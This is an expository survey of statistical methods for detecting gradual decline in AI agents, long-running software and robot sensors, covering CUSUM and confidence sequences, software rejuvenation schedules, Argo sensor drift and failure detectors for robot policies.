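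Their alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability, however often anyone checks them. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on the model's current error rate exceeds the upper bound on its original error rate by more than a tolerance set by the operator. If the error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 10%.

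The tolerance lets the monitor ignore changes that do no harm. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then distorted the digits in several ways and monitored whether the network's error rate rose by ten points. Shifting the digits within the image looked least serious to a person, but it was the only distortion that consistently raised the error rate that much. A monitor that looked for any change in the images would also have raised alarms for the harmless distortions.

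When the error rate may drift, this method tracks the average since deployment, so it is slow to detect decay in an agent that has run well for a long time. Suppose an agent passes 80% of its first 10,000 tests and then only 70%, and the tolerance is five points. The average takes another 10,000 tests to fall to 75%, even before allowing for uncertainty. CUSUM avoids this because its reset discards the old successes. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a similar remedy, which starts a new test at every observation and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee, which then limits how often false alarms occur on average but not the chance that one ever occurs.

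E-detectors achieve this with few assumptions about the data, and the results need not be independent or follow a known distribution. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) interprets the method in terms of gambling. A new gambler arrives at each observation with one unit of money and bets that the results will be worse than the healthy rate. If the agent is healthy, no gambler can expect to profit, so the expected total of their money never exceeds the number of observations so far. An alarm that sounds when the total reaches 10,000 will therefore take at least 10,000 observations, on average, to go off falsely.

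The gamblers can also spread their bets over declines of different sizes, whereas a plain CUSUM is designed for one size chosen in advance. A CUSUM designed to detect a fall to 50% adds 0.92 for a failure and subtracts 0.47 for a pass. If the pass rate stays above about 66%, as it does in a fall to 77%, the score tends downwards and the CUSUM would raise an alarm only by chance. A CUSUM designed for a fall to 77% would detect a fall to 50%, but with a threshold of 9.2 it would take about 180 tests, compared with 41 for the CUSUM designed for a fall to 50%.

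Shin and colleagues applied an e-detector to the points difference in each of the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points, and set the false alarm rate to at most one per 1,000 games, or more than ten regular seasons. The procedure detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. This is a useful demonstration on a single change that basketball fans already knew about, but it does not measure how quickly the method would detect decay in an agent.

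### Late results, missing results and proxies

The calculations so far assume that the operator learns immediately whether each action was correct. For the agent that orders parts for a manufacturer, the operator may not learn the outcome of an order for three weeks. The continuously valid tests still control false alarms when results come late, but the wait adds to the detection delay. If detection requires 34 days of results, the alarm comes after about 55 days, and the agent keeps placing orders during that time.

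Missing results can bias the estimate as well as delay it. If the operator scores only completed orders, the count leaves out orders that stall because the agent misunderstood a supplier. The pass rate can then stay steady, or even rise, while the agent gets worse. Counting an order as a failure once it passes a deadline removes this bias, but it also penalises the agent for slow suppliers.

Operators can fill some of the gaps with an automated judge. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that averages the judge's verdicts on many cases, then corrects that average using the few cases where the true result is also known. The correction removes the judge's average bias, so a poor judge slows detection but does not undermine the monitor's false alarm guarantee.

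They tested this on a small language model answering questions, with one true label and 15 judged answers at each step. From step 200 they gave the model questions that it could not answer, and its average error rate crossed the allowed limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. Better judges led to earlier alarms, with the average falling from step 509 with the weakest judge to step 450 with the strongest. All these alarms came long after the limit had been crossed, even though the researchers had allowed a generous 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The test also made the questions harder instead of making the model less competent, so it measured how fast the monitor responds but did not directly test whether it detects competence decay.

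When true results are too scarce even for this correction, the operator must rely on a proxy, such as response time or the model's confidence. A proxy can at best preserve the information in the original observations, because processing data cannot add any. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) shows how losing information increases the delay. If a score keeps only a quarter of the divergence, detection takes about four times as long. If the decline does not affect the proxy at all, the divergence is zero and no amount of proxy data will reveal the decline.

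Itkin compared the theoretical minimum delay with the delay of monitors that try to detect when a language model starts to state things its source documents do not support. With one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), the theoretical minimum was about 1.3 tokens. The best monitors took 11 to 13 tokens when they detected the start, but they missed more than two thirds of the cases. Counting the misses raised the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the learned score, which used only about 22% of the information in the measurements. The 1.3-token minimum is rough because it assumes that the measurements follow a bell-shaped distribution, which fitted them poorly when Itkin built a monitor on it.

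Operators often try to make a noisy proxy more reliable by requiring several warnings in a row. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested this on failures in language models' answers, requiring 1, 16 or 64 consecutive flagged tokens and adjusting the threshold each time to keep the false alarm rate at 5%. Requiring a longer run allowed a lower threshold, so the monitor flagged more tokens before the failure. But the first alarm did not come earlier, because the monitor had to wait for the run to finish.

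Results from an agent are also seldom independent. One mistake left in the context can cause a cluster of failures, and a CUSUM that treats them as separate evidence will raise too many alarms. Lai extended the optimality theory to dependent data in 1998, but applying it requires a model of how each result depends on earlier ones. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) proposes monitoring a score for each completed interaction, conditional on everything before it, because users, tools and earlier answers all influence later ones. The paper does not test how much this improves detection.

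### From an alarm to a handback

Even a sensitive monitor raises mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of runs fail, and the monitor raises an alarm in 90% of those runs and in 5% of the rest. In 10,000 runs, it raises an alarm in 90 of the 100 that fail and 495 of the 9,900 that don't, so only about 15% of its alarms are true. Its AUROC is still 0.925, which looks excellent.

Catching every failure would raise the share of alarms that are true only to about 17%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 27%. The failure rate matters just as much, since 36% of alarms are true if 3% of runs fail. An alarm therefore deserves more weight when the agent's risk of failure has risen with age.

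Running a second check before interrupting a person can improve these odds. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 77% of the runs that fail both checks are true failures, although the pair catches only 81% of failures. Reading the same log twice would help much less, because both readings tend to contain the same errors. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) describes a procedure in which the operator responds to a CUSUM alarm by collecting data as fast as possible until the alarm clears or the process stops. For an AI agent, this could mean a burst of canary tests while it waits to place its next order.

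Whether to hand back control depends on costs as well as probabilities. Let *P* be the probability that the run will fail if the agent continues, and *L* the harm this would cause. Continuing has an expected cost of *P* × *L*. Handing back costs *C* for the interruption, and some harm *M* may still occur if the run was failing, because the person may act too late or make the wrong decision. The expected cost of handing back is therefore *C* + *P* × *M*. Handing back is cheaper when

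*P* × (*L* − *M*) > *C*,

or in words, when the probability of failure times the harm averted exceeds the cost of interruption.

Suppose interrupting a purchasing manager costs $50 of working time, and taking over a failing order prevents $1,000 of losses. Handing the order back to the manager is worthwhile if the probability of failure is above 5%, so an alarm that is correct 15% of the time justifies it. If taking over would prevent only $200 of losses, the probability would have to exceed 25%, and the manager should wait for more evidence. In general, such an alarm justifies a handback when the losses prevented are more than 6.5 times the cost of the interruption. Without an alarm, the probability of failure is only about 0.1%, and the losses prevented would have to be more than about 940 times the cost.

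This rule compares acting now with never acting, but a monitor can usually wait for another observation. Shiryaev solved a version of that problem in 1963. According to Karunamuni and Zhang's summary in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, the best policy is to stop as soon as the probability that a change has occurred exceeds a fixed level. The result assumes that a change is equally likely at every step if it has not happened yet, which poorly describes a part that wears out. Waiting also uses up lead time. Once the agent has sent a wrong order that nobody can cancel, handing back cannot prevent harm from that order, even if the alarm is certain to be correct.

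A CUSUM alarm indicates that competence has declined, but the next task may still be likely to succeed. If the agent's success rate on real tasks falls from 80% to 77%, its failure rate rises from 20% to 23%. Knowing this for certain would change the decision about whether to interrupt the next task only if the loss from interrupting is between 20% and 23% of the harm from a failure it would prevent. Over 1,000 tasks, however, the same decline causes about 30 extra failures. A restart or repair is therefore worthwhile if the loss from it is smaller than the loss from those failures, even when handing each task to a person is not.

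## Endurance tests and logs of long-running software

Research on planned restarts began with telephone systems. In *Software rejuvenation* (1995), Huang, Kintala and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Laboratories proposed restarting servers periodically, when they are least busy. According to Trivedi and Vaidyanathan's *Software Rejuvenation*, AT&T used the method in the system that collected billing data for most US telephone exchanges.

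A restart helps because the effects of several common faults accumulate while a program runs. One such fault is the memory leak, in which a program never releases memory it has finished using. A program may also fail to release its lock on a file, so every process that needs to change the file has to wait. Rounding errors can build up in stored numbers, as they did in the Patriot's clock. *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* proves, for a mathematical model of a server, that the failure rate settles at a constant level without leaks and rises as leaks accumulate.

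The faults that cause software ageing often do no visible harm at first, so a list of past failures reveals them too late. Researchers instead run a program under load for days and record its free memory, response times and other measurements. If the load stays constant, a lasting trend in these measurements points to ageing.

### Trends in networked workstations

Garg, van Moorsel and colleagues (1998), in *A Methodology for Detection and Estimation of Software Aging*, recorded the resource use of eight Unix workstations at Duke University every 15 minutes for about 53 days. Four machines went down a total of 12 times. For each outage, the researchers looked for a resource that had nearly run out just beforehand. One machine had exhausted its swap space, the part of the disk that holds data when memory is full, and two others had run out of memory. The fourth machine went down four times,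 each time between six minutes and six hours after a file server went down. Someone who only counted its failures could have concluded that it was ageing.

To find out whether a resource was declining, Garg and colleagues used a version of the Mann–Kendall trend test that allows for daily cycles. The plain test compares each reading with every later one, adding 1 for a rise and subtracting 1 for a fall. Suppose six successive readings of a server's free memory are 100, 98, 99, 95, 94 and 92 megabytes. Of the 15 pairs, only the step from 98 to 99 is a rise, so the score *S* is 1 − 14 = −13. If there were no trend, all 720 possible orders of the six readings would be equally likely. Only 12 of them give a score at least this far from zero in either direction, so *p* is 12/720, or about 0.02.

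Sen's slope estimates how fast the memory is falling. It divides the change between each pair of readings by the number of intervals separating them, then takes the median of the 15 results, which here is −1.5 megabytes per interval. Because it is a median, one freak reading hardly affects it. If the server starts to fail when 50 megabytes are left, it can lose another 42, which will take 28 more intervals at this rate. With only six readings, however, the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to −0.6, so the server could reach 50 megabytes after anywhere from 17 to 66 intervals.

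The test is designed for a completed record. Repeating it on a live server as readings arrive produces too many false alarms, which a sequential method such as CUSUM can control.

Garg and colleagues published slopes for the three machines that had no outages. At the measured rates, free memory would run out after 70, 162 and 337 days, swap space after 585 days or more, and the table of open files after more than 5,000 days. Operators can use these estimates to decide which resource to watch. A significant trend means little by itself. All six resources tested on each machine had one, so an alarm set to sound on any significant trend would have sounded on all three machines, even though they kept running throughout the study.

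The forecasts remained untested because even the shortest extended beyond the 53 days of data. Garg and colleagues acknowledged that such estimates did not fully explain when machines failed. Each estimate covers one resource and leaves out sudden peaks in use, the daily cycle and interactions between resources.

### When a straight line misleads

Extrapolation assumes that a resource will keep declining at the same rate, but that rate can change with the workload. *Analysis of Software Aging in a Web Server* (Grottke, Li and colleagues, 2006) describes a later study that allowed for this by dividing the workload into eight states. Some servers age with the work they have done since the last restart, such as the number of requests served. *Deterministic Models of Software Aging and Optimal Rejuvenation Schedules* (Andrzejak and Silva, 2007) illustrates this with a popular server program.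 A forecast in days for such a server will be too early if traffic falls and too late if it grows.

The operating system can also change the trend. Bahaa Eldin, Mohamead and Deraz (2009), in *Increasing Server Availability for Overall System Security*, analysed records from an overloaded web server. As free memory neared its lower limit, the system moved data to disk and freed some memory, so free memory never fell to zero as a forecast would suggest. Swap use rose in jumps at fixed intervals. A neural network predicted it with an average error of 0.3%, compared with 4.5% for an earlier statistical method. These figures measure only how well each method predicts swap use, and a server can fail at many levels of swap use.

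### Android phones

Cotroneo, Iannillo and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study on Software Aging across Android Versions and Vendors*, measured how long apps took to open, because memory growth matters to a phone's owner only if it makes the phone slower or less reliable. They ran 72 six-hour tests on phones from Samsung, Huawei, LG and HTC, using Android versions 5 to 7. A program produced a random touch, app switch or other input every half second. It also closed and reopened the apps every minute, so that faults inside the apps could not build up and any remaining trend would come from Android itself.

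Launch times rose significantly in 31 of the 48 tests on Android 6, and further trend tests confirmed 29 of these. After six hours, apps took an estimated 0.38 seconds longer to open on average, and 2.5 seconds longer in the worst test. Some phones became unusable, taking more than ten seconds to respond. Phones aged at different rates, and faster with a set of Chinese apps than with a European set. Newer versions of Android did not age significantly more slowly. The researchers ran each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the trend varies between identical runs.

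Memory growth was a useful but imperfect sign of the slowdown. Launch times tended to rise faster in tests where the System Server, the process that manages apps, took up memory faster (a rank correlation of 0.65). For the process that handles sound and video, the correlation was −0.51, so watching its memory would have misled an operator. The System Server's memory grew faster after the Huawei phone moved from Android 5 to 6 and more slowly after the Samsung phone moved from 6 to 7, but neither update significantly affected how fast launch times rose.

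To test whether stale data caused the slowdown, the researchers modified Android on the LG phone to empty six lists in the System Server once an hour. The lists held disposable data such as old log messages. Over three repetitions, this cut the rise in launch times by 46% on average, and apps took 87% longer to become 200 milliseconds slower. Closing the apps every minute had not prevented the ageing because the stale data was in the layer below them, so a restart must include the part of the system that ages.

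Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues (2021), in *Software Micro-Rejuvenation for Android Mobile Systems*, turned this into a general method. The method looks for lists that keep growing and contain long-unused objects, and developers then decide which lists are safe to empty. Clearing part of an AI agent's context is a similar partial restart, except that nobody may know which parts the agent will need later.

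### Servers that run AI models

An AI agent also depends on the software that serves its model, which loads the model onto a graphics processor and answers requests for weeks or months. Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, ran one small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, in six set-ups for 36 hours each. Four used vLLM, a widely used open-source server, with either its older or its newer engine. Two of those ran vLLM inside Triton, a more general server from Nvidia. The other two used a simple server built on the PyTorch library. The memory private to the server process grew in all six:

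| Set-up | Memory growth per hour |
|---|---|
| vLLM, newer engine | 1.8 KB |
| vLLM, newer engine, inside Triton | 5.9 KB |
| vLLM, older engine | 13 KB |
| Simple server, overloaded | 31 KB |
| Simple server, light load | 103 KB |
| vLLM, older engine, inside Triton | 157 KB |

The model was the same throughout, so the differences must come from the software around it. The simple server leaked faster under a light load, which suggests this leak depends more on elapsed time than on the number of requests. The exact rates are uncertain, because each set-up ran only once and the confidence interval for the fastest leak is 33 to 228 KB per hour.

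Users would not have noticed the memory growth, because response times, throughput and the share of dropped requests stayed nearly constant in the main runs. Even the fastest leak would add only about 110 megabytes in 30 days, so a server with 10 gigabytes to spare could run for more than seven years. An alarm triggered by significant memory growth would therefore have gone off on all six servers, although none needed a restart. Basing the alarm on the estimated time until memory runs out would have avoided these unnecessary alarms.

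That estimate can also miss a leak. With the older vLLM engine inside Triton, memory stayed level for long periods and then jumped by several megabytes, so a line fitted between two jumps would have shown no leak.

Cotroneo and Cukic also corrected for the correlation between successive memory readings, which many earlier studies had not done. Each reading is almost identical to the one five seconds before it, so a long record contains much less evidence than the same number of independent readings would. For example, 36 hours of readings gives about 25,900 values. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.99, the correction divides this number by (1 + 0.99)/(1 − 0.99) = 199, leaving the equivalent of about 130 independent readings. Treating every reading as independent can easily make random wandering look like a trend. Cotroneo and Cukic also ran about 200 trend tests, of which around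 ten would be significant at the 5% level by chance, so they used a stricter criterion that limits the expected share of false findings to 10%.

Programs written by AI models can age as well. Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025), in *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, had an AI tool write four web applications and put each under constant load for 50 hours. The server's memory use rose in all four tests, while response times rose in two and fell in two. Memory use grew fastest with a credit card application, by about 1.5 gigabytes, yet its response times fell. The study had no human-written versions for comparison, so it cannot show whether AI-written code ages faster.

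### How often to restart

If restarts do little harm and failures do a lot, an operator can restart on a schedule without waiting for an alarm. The best interval depends on how the hazard grows. Suppose the hazard *t* hours after a restart is *a* × *t*, rising steadily from zero. Suppose also that the operator repairs each failure without resetting the system's age, for example by fixing a damaged record while the program keeps running. The expected number of failures in an interval of *T* hours is then the area under the hazard line, *aT*²/2.

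Let a planned restart cost *R* and a failure cost *F*. Each interval costs *R* + *F* × *aT*²/2 on average. Dividing by *T* gives the cost per hour:

*R*/*T* + *aFT*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term, because restarts are less frequent, but increase the second, because the system spends more time at an age when it often fails. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*R*/*T*² + *aF*/2, equals zero. The best interval is therefore

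*T*\* = √(2*R*/(*aF*))

For example, suppose a restart takes a service down for 3 minutes, a failure takes it down for 60, and the hazard rises by 0.00004 per hour with each hour of running. *T*\* is then √(6/0.0024), or 50 hours. On this schedule, the service fails about once in every 20 intervals and is down for an average of 0.12 minutes per hour, half from restarts and half from failures. Restarting every 25 hours or every 100 hours would raise the downtime by only 25%. Since *T*\* is inversely proportional to the square root of *a*, an operator who misjudges *a* by a factor of four still chooses an interval between 25 and 100 hours.

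In practice a crash often forces a restart, which also resets the system's age. This makes the best interval slightly longer, between 51 and 52 hours in this example.

Suppose an operator restarts the software every *T* hours, each restart costs *R*, and each failure costs *F*. If the hazard is constant at *λ*, the expected number of failures between restarts is *λT*, and the cost per hour is *R*/*T* + *λF*. The failure term doesn't depend on *T*, so scheduled restarts add cost without preventing failures, and the cheapest policy is not to schedule restarts. An operator therefore needs evidence that the hazard rises with running time before adopting a restart schedule.

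Restarting software can itself carry a risk of failure. At Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, a program that monitored hundreds of sensors used steadily more memory and processor time over 15 days while collecting a constant amount of data. *Optimizing System Quality of Service through Rejuvenation for Long-Running Applications* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2015) uses this record to motivate a model of a control system that moves its urgent tasks to a backup computer before each restart and back afterwards. Either move can fail. If the hazard grows in proportion to time, the model's formula reduces to the square root above, with the chance of a failed move as the restart cost.

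Guo and colleagues simulated a hazard that grew with the square of time and a network that failed in one move per million. When the system restarted every ten time units, it could run for 1,004 units before the probability that it had not failed fell below 99.97%. When it restarted after every unit, it could run for only 151, because the moves caused most of the failures. The researchers assumed these failure rates rather than estimating them from the Fermilab record, so the simulation shows that restarting too often can do harm but not how often Fermilab should restart.

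### The Boeing 787 and limits on running time

Some ageing faults produce no trend before they cause a failure. In 2015 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power of their Boeing 787s at regular intervals. An aircraft powered continuously for 248 days could lose all its alternating current, because a software counter in the generator control units would overflow, or pass the largest number it could hold. The 248-day limit fits a counter that goes up by one every hundredth of a second and can hold numbers up to about 2³¹, which it would reach after 248.6 days.

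The aircraft's four main control units overflow at the same time if they were started at the same time. IndustryWeek's *FAA Warns Boeing 787 Bug Could Shut Off Aircraft Power* quotes the FAA's warning that this would happen "regardless of flight phase". AVweb's *FAA Mandates 787 Electrical Reboots* reports that the FAA learned of the fault from Boeing and put the order into force immediately, without first publishing a proposal.

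Extrapolating from memory use or response time would not have helped, because a counter can overflow without affecting either beforehand. This fault cannot cause a failure until the counter is full, and then failure is certain. Running time alone predicts the failure exactly, so an airline can choose whatever lead time suits its maintenance schedule. Someone has to understand the fault to calculate a fixed limit like this, and the limit protects against only that fault. The Patriot's users never received such a limit. In 2018 the FAA replaced the order with one that required new software for the control units.

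The 787 has had other limits of this kind. An FAA notice of January 2020 mentions a 2016 order prompted by a report that all three flight control modules might reset at the same time after 22 days of continuous power. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) requires airlines to switch the power off and on because the aircraft may lose a monitoring function after 51 days of continuous power. That function checks the age of messages on the aircraft's data network so that the cockpit does not display old data as current. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, its loss could give pilots misleading airspeed and altitude readings and disable the horns that warn of a stall or excessive speed.

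### Wrong output from a healthy process

Old data on a cockpit display takes no more memory or processing time than current data, so resource measurements would not reveal it. The 51-day fault is especially dangerous because it disables the check that would have caught the error. Garg and colleagues listed inconsistent data among the known results of software ageing, alongside crashes and hangs, but their measurements could only warn of failures in which a resource ran out. According to Cotroneo and colleagues' account of that study, ageing caused 33% of the failures on the Duke workstations, so even a perfect forecast of resource exhaustion could not have predicted the other two thirds.

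Performance logs miss more when the software is an AI agent. Cotroneo and Cukic recorded when each request arrived, how long the answer took and how many tokens it contained, but not whether the answer was right. An agent that has lost an instruction during compaction can still send well-formed requests to a server with plenty of free memory and receive prompt replies. None of these measurements would distinguish it from an agent that still has the instruction.

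## Sensor wear and failure detection in robots

A worn or dirty sensor can send wrong readings while the robot's memory use and response times stay normal. Finding the error requires comparing the readings with another source for the same quantity. Oceanographers have done this for about two decades with instruments they can rarely retrieve.

### Records of drift

The Argo programme measures the oceans with autonomous floats that record pressure, temperature and electrical conductivity at a series of depths, then surface and send the data by satellite. The programme calculates salinity from these three measurements. Crews seldom recover a float, so its conductivity sensor may run for years without recalibration while dirt or physical changes alter its readings.

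*Argo salinity* (Wong, Gilson and Cabanes, 2023) describes how the programme finds this drift. For each float, an algorithm estimates the salinity along its path from nearby measurements by ships and by other floats that analysts have judged accurate. It compares this estimate with the float's own readings at the temperature levels where salinity varies least, and fits a trend to the differences over many profiles so that a passing patch of unusual water is not mistaken for drift. An operator then decides whether the trend comes from the sensor or the ocean, and either corrects the data or marks them as bad. This process usually takes 12 to 18 months because the operator needs a long series of profiles and time to inspect it.

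By April 2022, about 10% of all profiles showed correctable drift towards too much salt, and 4% showed correctable drift towards too little. Another 12% could not be corrected because of severe drift or other malfunctions, 54% were sound, and 20% had not yet been assessed. About a third of the assessed profiles were therefore faulty. The share of floats that ever drift is probably higher, because a float that starts to drift in its fourth year has already contributed three years of good profiles.

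About 90% of the correctable salinity errors were below 0.03 on a scale where seawater measures about 35, so an alarm for implausible values would have missed them. But Wong and colleagues cite a comparison in which four of five ocean data products that use Argo measurements showed a false rise in global salinity after 2015, probably because they included drifting data before anyone had corrected it.

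Many floats drifted for the same reason. From 2015, one manufacturer's sensors contained a sealing material that deteriorated early, and the share of profiles with correctable drift toward high salinity peaked at about 17% in 2017–18. Drift toward low salinity peaked at 28% in 2001–02, when floats spent 6 to 18 hours at the surface sending each profile and their sensors picked up contamination there. A newer satellite link cut that time to about half an hour, and this drift became rarer.

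A laboratory can separate drift from real change more easily, because it controls what the sensor measures. In *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*, Vergara and colleagues (2012) exposed the same 16 metal-oxide sensors to six known gases at various concentrations. They took 13,910 measurements over 36 months between 2007 and 2011. Classifiers trained to identify the gas from early readings were less accurate on later ones, although the gases were the same.

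One remedy for gas sensor drift is to combine several classifiers trained at different times, giving each a weight. This handles drift better than a single old classifier, but training new classifiers requires a continuing supply of known gas samples. A robot that checks a factory for gas leaks would need a bottle of reference gas at its charging station, or regular visits from a technician with one.

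### The innovation test

A moving robot needs to detect sensor problems much sooner than an ocean float does. Many robots already run a filter, a program that combines sensor readings and known movements into a running estimate of quantities such as position. The filter predicts each reading before it arrives, so each reading also serves as a check on the prediction. The difference between the predicted and actual readings is called the innovation.

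The size of an innovation means little until it is compared with the normal variation. The filter therefore keeps an expected variance *S*, the sum of the sensor's noise variance and the variance of the prediction. The test squares the innovation *ν* and divides by *S*:

*q* = *ν*²/*S*

If the sensor and the filter's model are both correct, *q* averages 1 for a single measurement. If the noise is also Gaussian, *q* exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

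Suppose a robot's range sensor has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, dust adds a constant error, or bias, of 0.05 m, and the prediction is nearly exact and comes from a source the dust does not affect. The average of *q* rises from 1 to 1 + (0.05/0.1)², or 1.25. For a single reading, *q* exceeds 3.84 about 8% of the time instead of 5%, so one reading provides almost no evidence of the bias. The average of *q* over 100 independent readings varies much less, and its 95% limit is 1.24. The biased sensor exceeds that limit about half the time.

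Squaring discards the sign of each error, which is the best evidence of a bias. The average of 16 innovations has a standard deviation of 0.025 m, so a bias of 0.05 m shifts it by two standard deviations and puts it outside the 95% limits about half the time. This takes a sixth as many readings as the squared test. The squared test is still useful because it also responds when a sensor becomes noisier without becoming biased.

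Robots take readings so quickly that a 5% false alarm rate per test is far too high. At ten readings a second, a robot that tests each block of 100 runs 360 tests an hour, and a healthy sensor sets off about 18 false alarms. A CUSUM on the innovations averages at least a month between false alarms and, by the simple formula for its delay, detects this bias in about 14 seconds.

### Why a filter can hide slow drift

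The 14-second figure holds only if the dust cannot affect the prediction. In practice, the filter usually corrects its estimate with each new reading, so a biased sensor also biases the next prediction.

Suppose the filter estimates the distance to a wall from this sensor alone, and moves its estimate by a tenth of each innovation. If the bias appears suddenly, the average innovation starts at 5 cm and shrinks by 10% with every reading. After 22 readings it is below 5 mm and the estimated distance is wrong by more than 4.5 cm, so the alarm can detect the bias only during those first readings.

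If the same bias builds up over 30 days at one reading a second, the average innovation never exceeds 0.2 micrometres. The estimate follows the sensor almost perfectly, so the innovation test gives the same results as for a sensor with no bias.

Some filters also adjust their assumed noise to match recent innovations. Even with an independent prediction, such a filter would respond to the 5 cm bias by raising the assumed noise from 0.1 m to about 0.112 m. The average of *q* would then return to 1, and the bias would look like ordinary noise. To detect slow drift, an engineer needs a reference outside the filter, such as a wall marker at a surveyed distance that the robot measures once a day.

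Extra sensors provide such a reference only if they fail independently. Suppose a robot carries three range sensors and uses the middle reading. At a true distance of 2.00 m, the clean sensor reads 2.00 m, but the two facing the dust read 2.05 and 2.06 m. The middle reading is 2.05 m, and a program that excludes the sensor furthest from it would exclude the only correct one. Ice caused the same kind of problem on Air France 447 by affecting more than one airspeed probe at once.

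If each sensor is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, at least two of the three are wrong at once about 0.03% of the time. If one error in ten instead comes from a cause that affects all three, this rises to about 0.12%. Better sensors would not remove that shared cause, but a sensor that works on a different principle might. Argo's checks have a similar risk because some of the reference data come from other floats. The ship measurements reduce this risk because a faulty batch of float sensors does not affect them.

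### Robots that ran for weeks

Few researchers have left a robot running long enough to observe wear. In *The STRANDS Project*, Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016) deployed mobile robots four times in offices and a care home. The robots checked fire doors, guided visitors and gave out information for a total of 104 days, and travelled 116 km. The longest of the 43 continuous runs lasted 28 days.

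In 2014, the average run lasted about 28 hours, and most failures came from software that crashed or froze. After the team made the software more robust, the seven runs of 2015 averaged almost nine days. One of these ended when a decorator switched the robot off, two ended because of bugs in the project's own software, and four ended because of faults in other hardware or software. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands, a fault that a firmware update later fixed. Hawes and colleagues mention other causes, including USB drivers, power cables and network problems, but they do not mention a worn or fouled sensor.

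These robots needed human help more often than their run lengths suggest, because a run ended only after an unrecoverable failure or when an expert had to step in unasked. A push from a care worker did not end a run. When something presses a robot's bumper, a hardware switch stops it from driving, and it has to ask someone nearby to push it clear. During the 2015 deployments, the robots made 325 such requests, and 177 led to a lasting recovery, or almost three a day. They also made 1,700 attempts to recover from navigation failures, for example by reversing or waiting, and 707 succeeded, some with help from bystanders.

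If a robot needs help more and more often, its wheels or sensors could be starting to wear. Hawes and colleagues give totals for each deployment, which don't show whether the robots got stuck more often as a run went on. The totals also don't separate the effects of wear from those of the surroundings, since successful recoveries clustered around doors and desks.

Some abilities improved with time. One robot learned to recognise people's usual movements after seeing the first fifth of each path. Its score, which combines how many paths it recognised with how often it was right, rose from 0.29 after one week of training data to 0.53 after five weeks. Such learning could hide wear, because a robot that avoids the places where it used to get stuck may need less help even as its sensors get worse.

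Each time a STRANDS robot docked to charge, its software reset its estimated position to the known position of the charging station, so errors could build up only between charges. The size of each correction would also be a good signal of drift, but an operator has to record it before the reset erases it. If the correction normally stays within 5 cm and then grows week by week after similar journeys, something in the wheels, sensors or map has changed.

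Total running time is a poor guide to how well a trial tests for gradual failure. Hawes and colleagues compare their project with CoBots, four robots that covered 1,006 km in about 1,280 hours over three years. The CoBots made 3,199 separate runs averaging less than half an hour, so they provide little evidence about software or position errors that build up over days without a restart, though hardware wear could still have accumulated from run to run. *Sobi* (Stuede, Westermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a guide robot that operated indoors for 16 days. It covered 66.6 km and charged itself between patrols, while a monitor restored failed software components. Sixteen days is long enough to test recovery software, but short compared with the years over which Argo sensors drift.

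### Detectors for learned robot policies

The STRANDS robots navigated with conventional software. Many newer robot arms instead use a learned policy, a neural network trained on human demonstrations to turn camera images into movements. A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that also follows written instructions, such as "put the mushroom in the plate". These policies can fail suddenly when the lighting or the objects change, so researchers have built detectors that monitor each attempt at a task and raise an alarm if it seems to be failing.

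*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) presents Sentinel, a detector with two parts. The first, STAC, measures whether the robot keeps changing its plan. The robot's policy predicts several movements ahead but carries out only the first few before predicting again, so successive plans overlap. STAC samples many possible plans each time, measures how much the overlapping parts differ, and adds up the differences over the attempt. It misses failures in which the robot's plans are consistent but wrong, so the second part uses a model to judge from video whether the task is progressing. GPT-4o, one of the models used for this, took 14 seconds on average to answer.

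*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns what successful attempts look like and scores how unusual the current camera images and robot positions are compared with those attempts. *SAFE* (2025) instead trains a small second network to predict failure from the activity inside the policy's own network. That activity differs between successful and failed attempts in similar ways across tasks, so the detector can work on tasks it was not trained on.

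Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, break a robot policy's internal activity into named features such as "gripper near the bowl". If the feature for closing the gripper is active but the feature for being near the bowl is not, their detector reports that the policy decided to close the gripper too early. With one policy, the named features reached an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the raw activity, and gave half as many false alarms. The detector learns from the part of each failed attempt after the failure begins, so a high score does not show that it gives advance warning.

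### How the detectors set their thresholds

Most of these detectors use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from scores in successful attempts. Suppose an operator records the highest score in each of 19 successful attempts and uses the largest as the threshold. If the next successful attempt takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm. That 5% applies to the whole attempt, however often the detector checks the score.

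The lowest false alarm rate that can be guaranteed depends on the number of calibration attempts. Agia and colleagues had ten successful attempts for their real robot, so the lowest rate they could guarantee was 1 in 11, or about 9%. Guaranteeing a rate of 1% would take 99.

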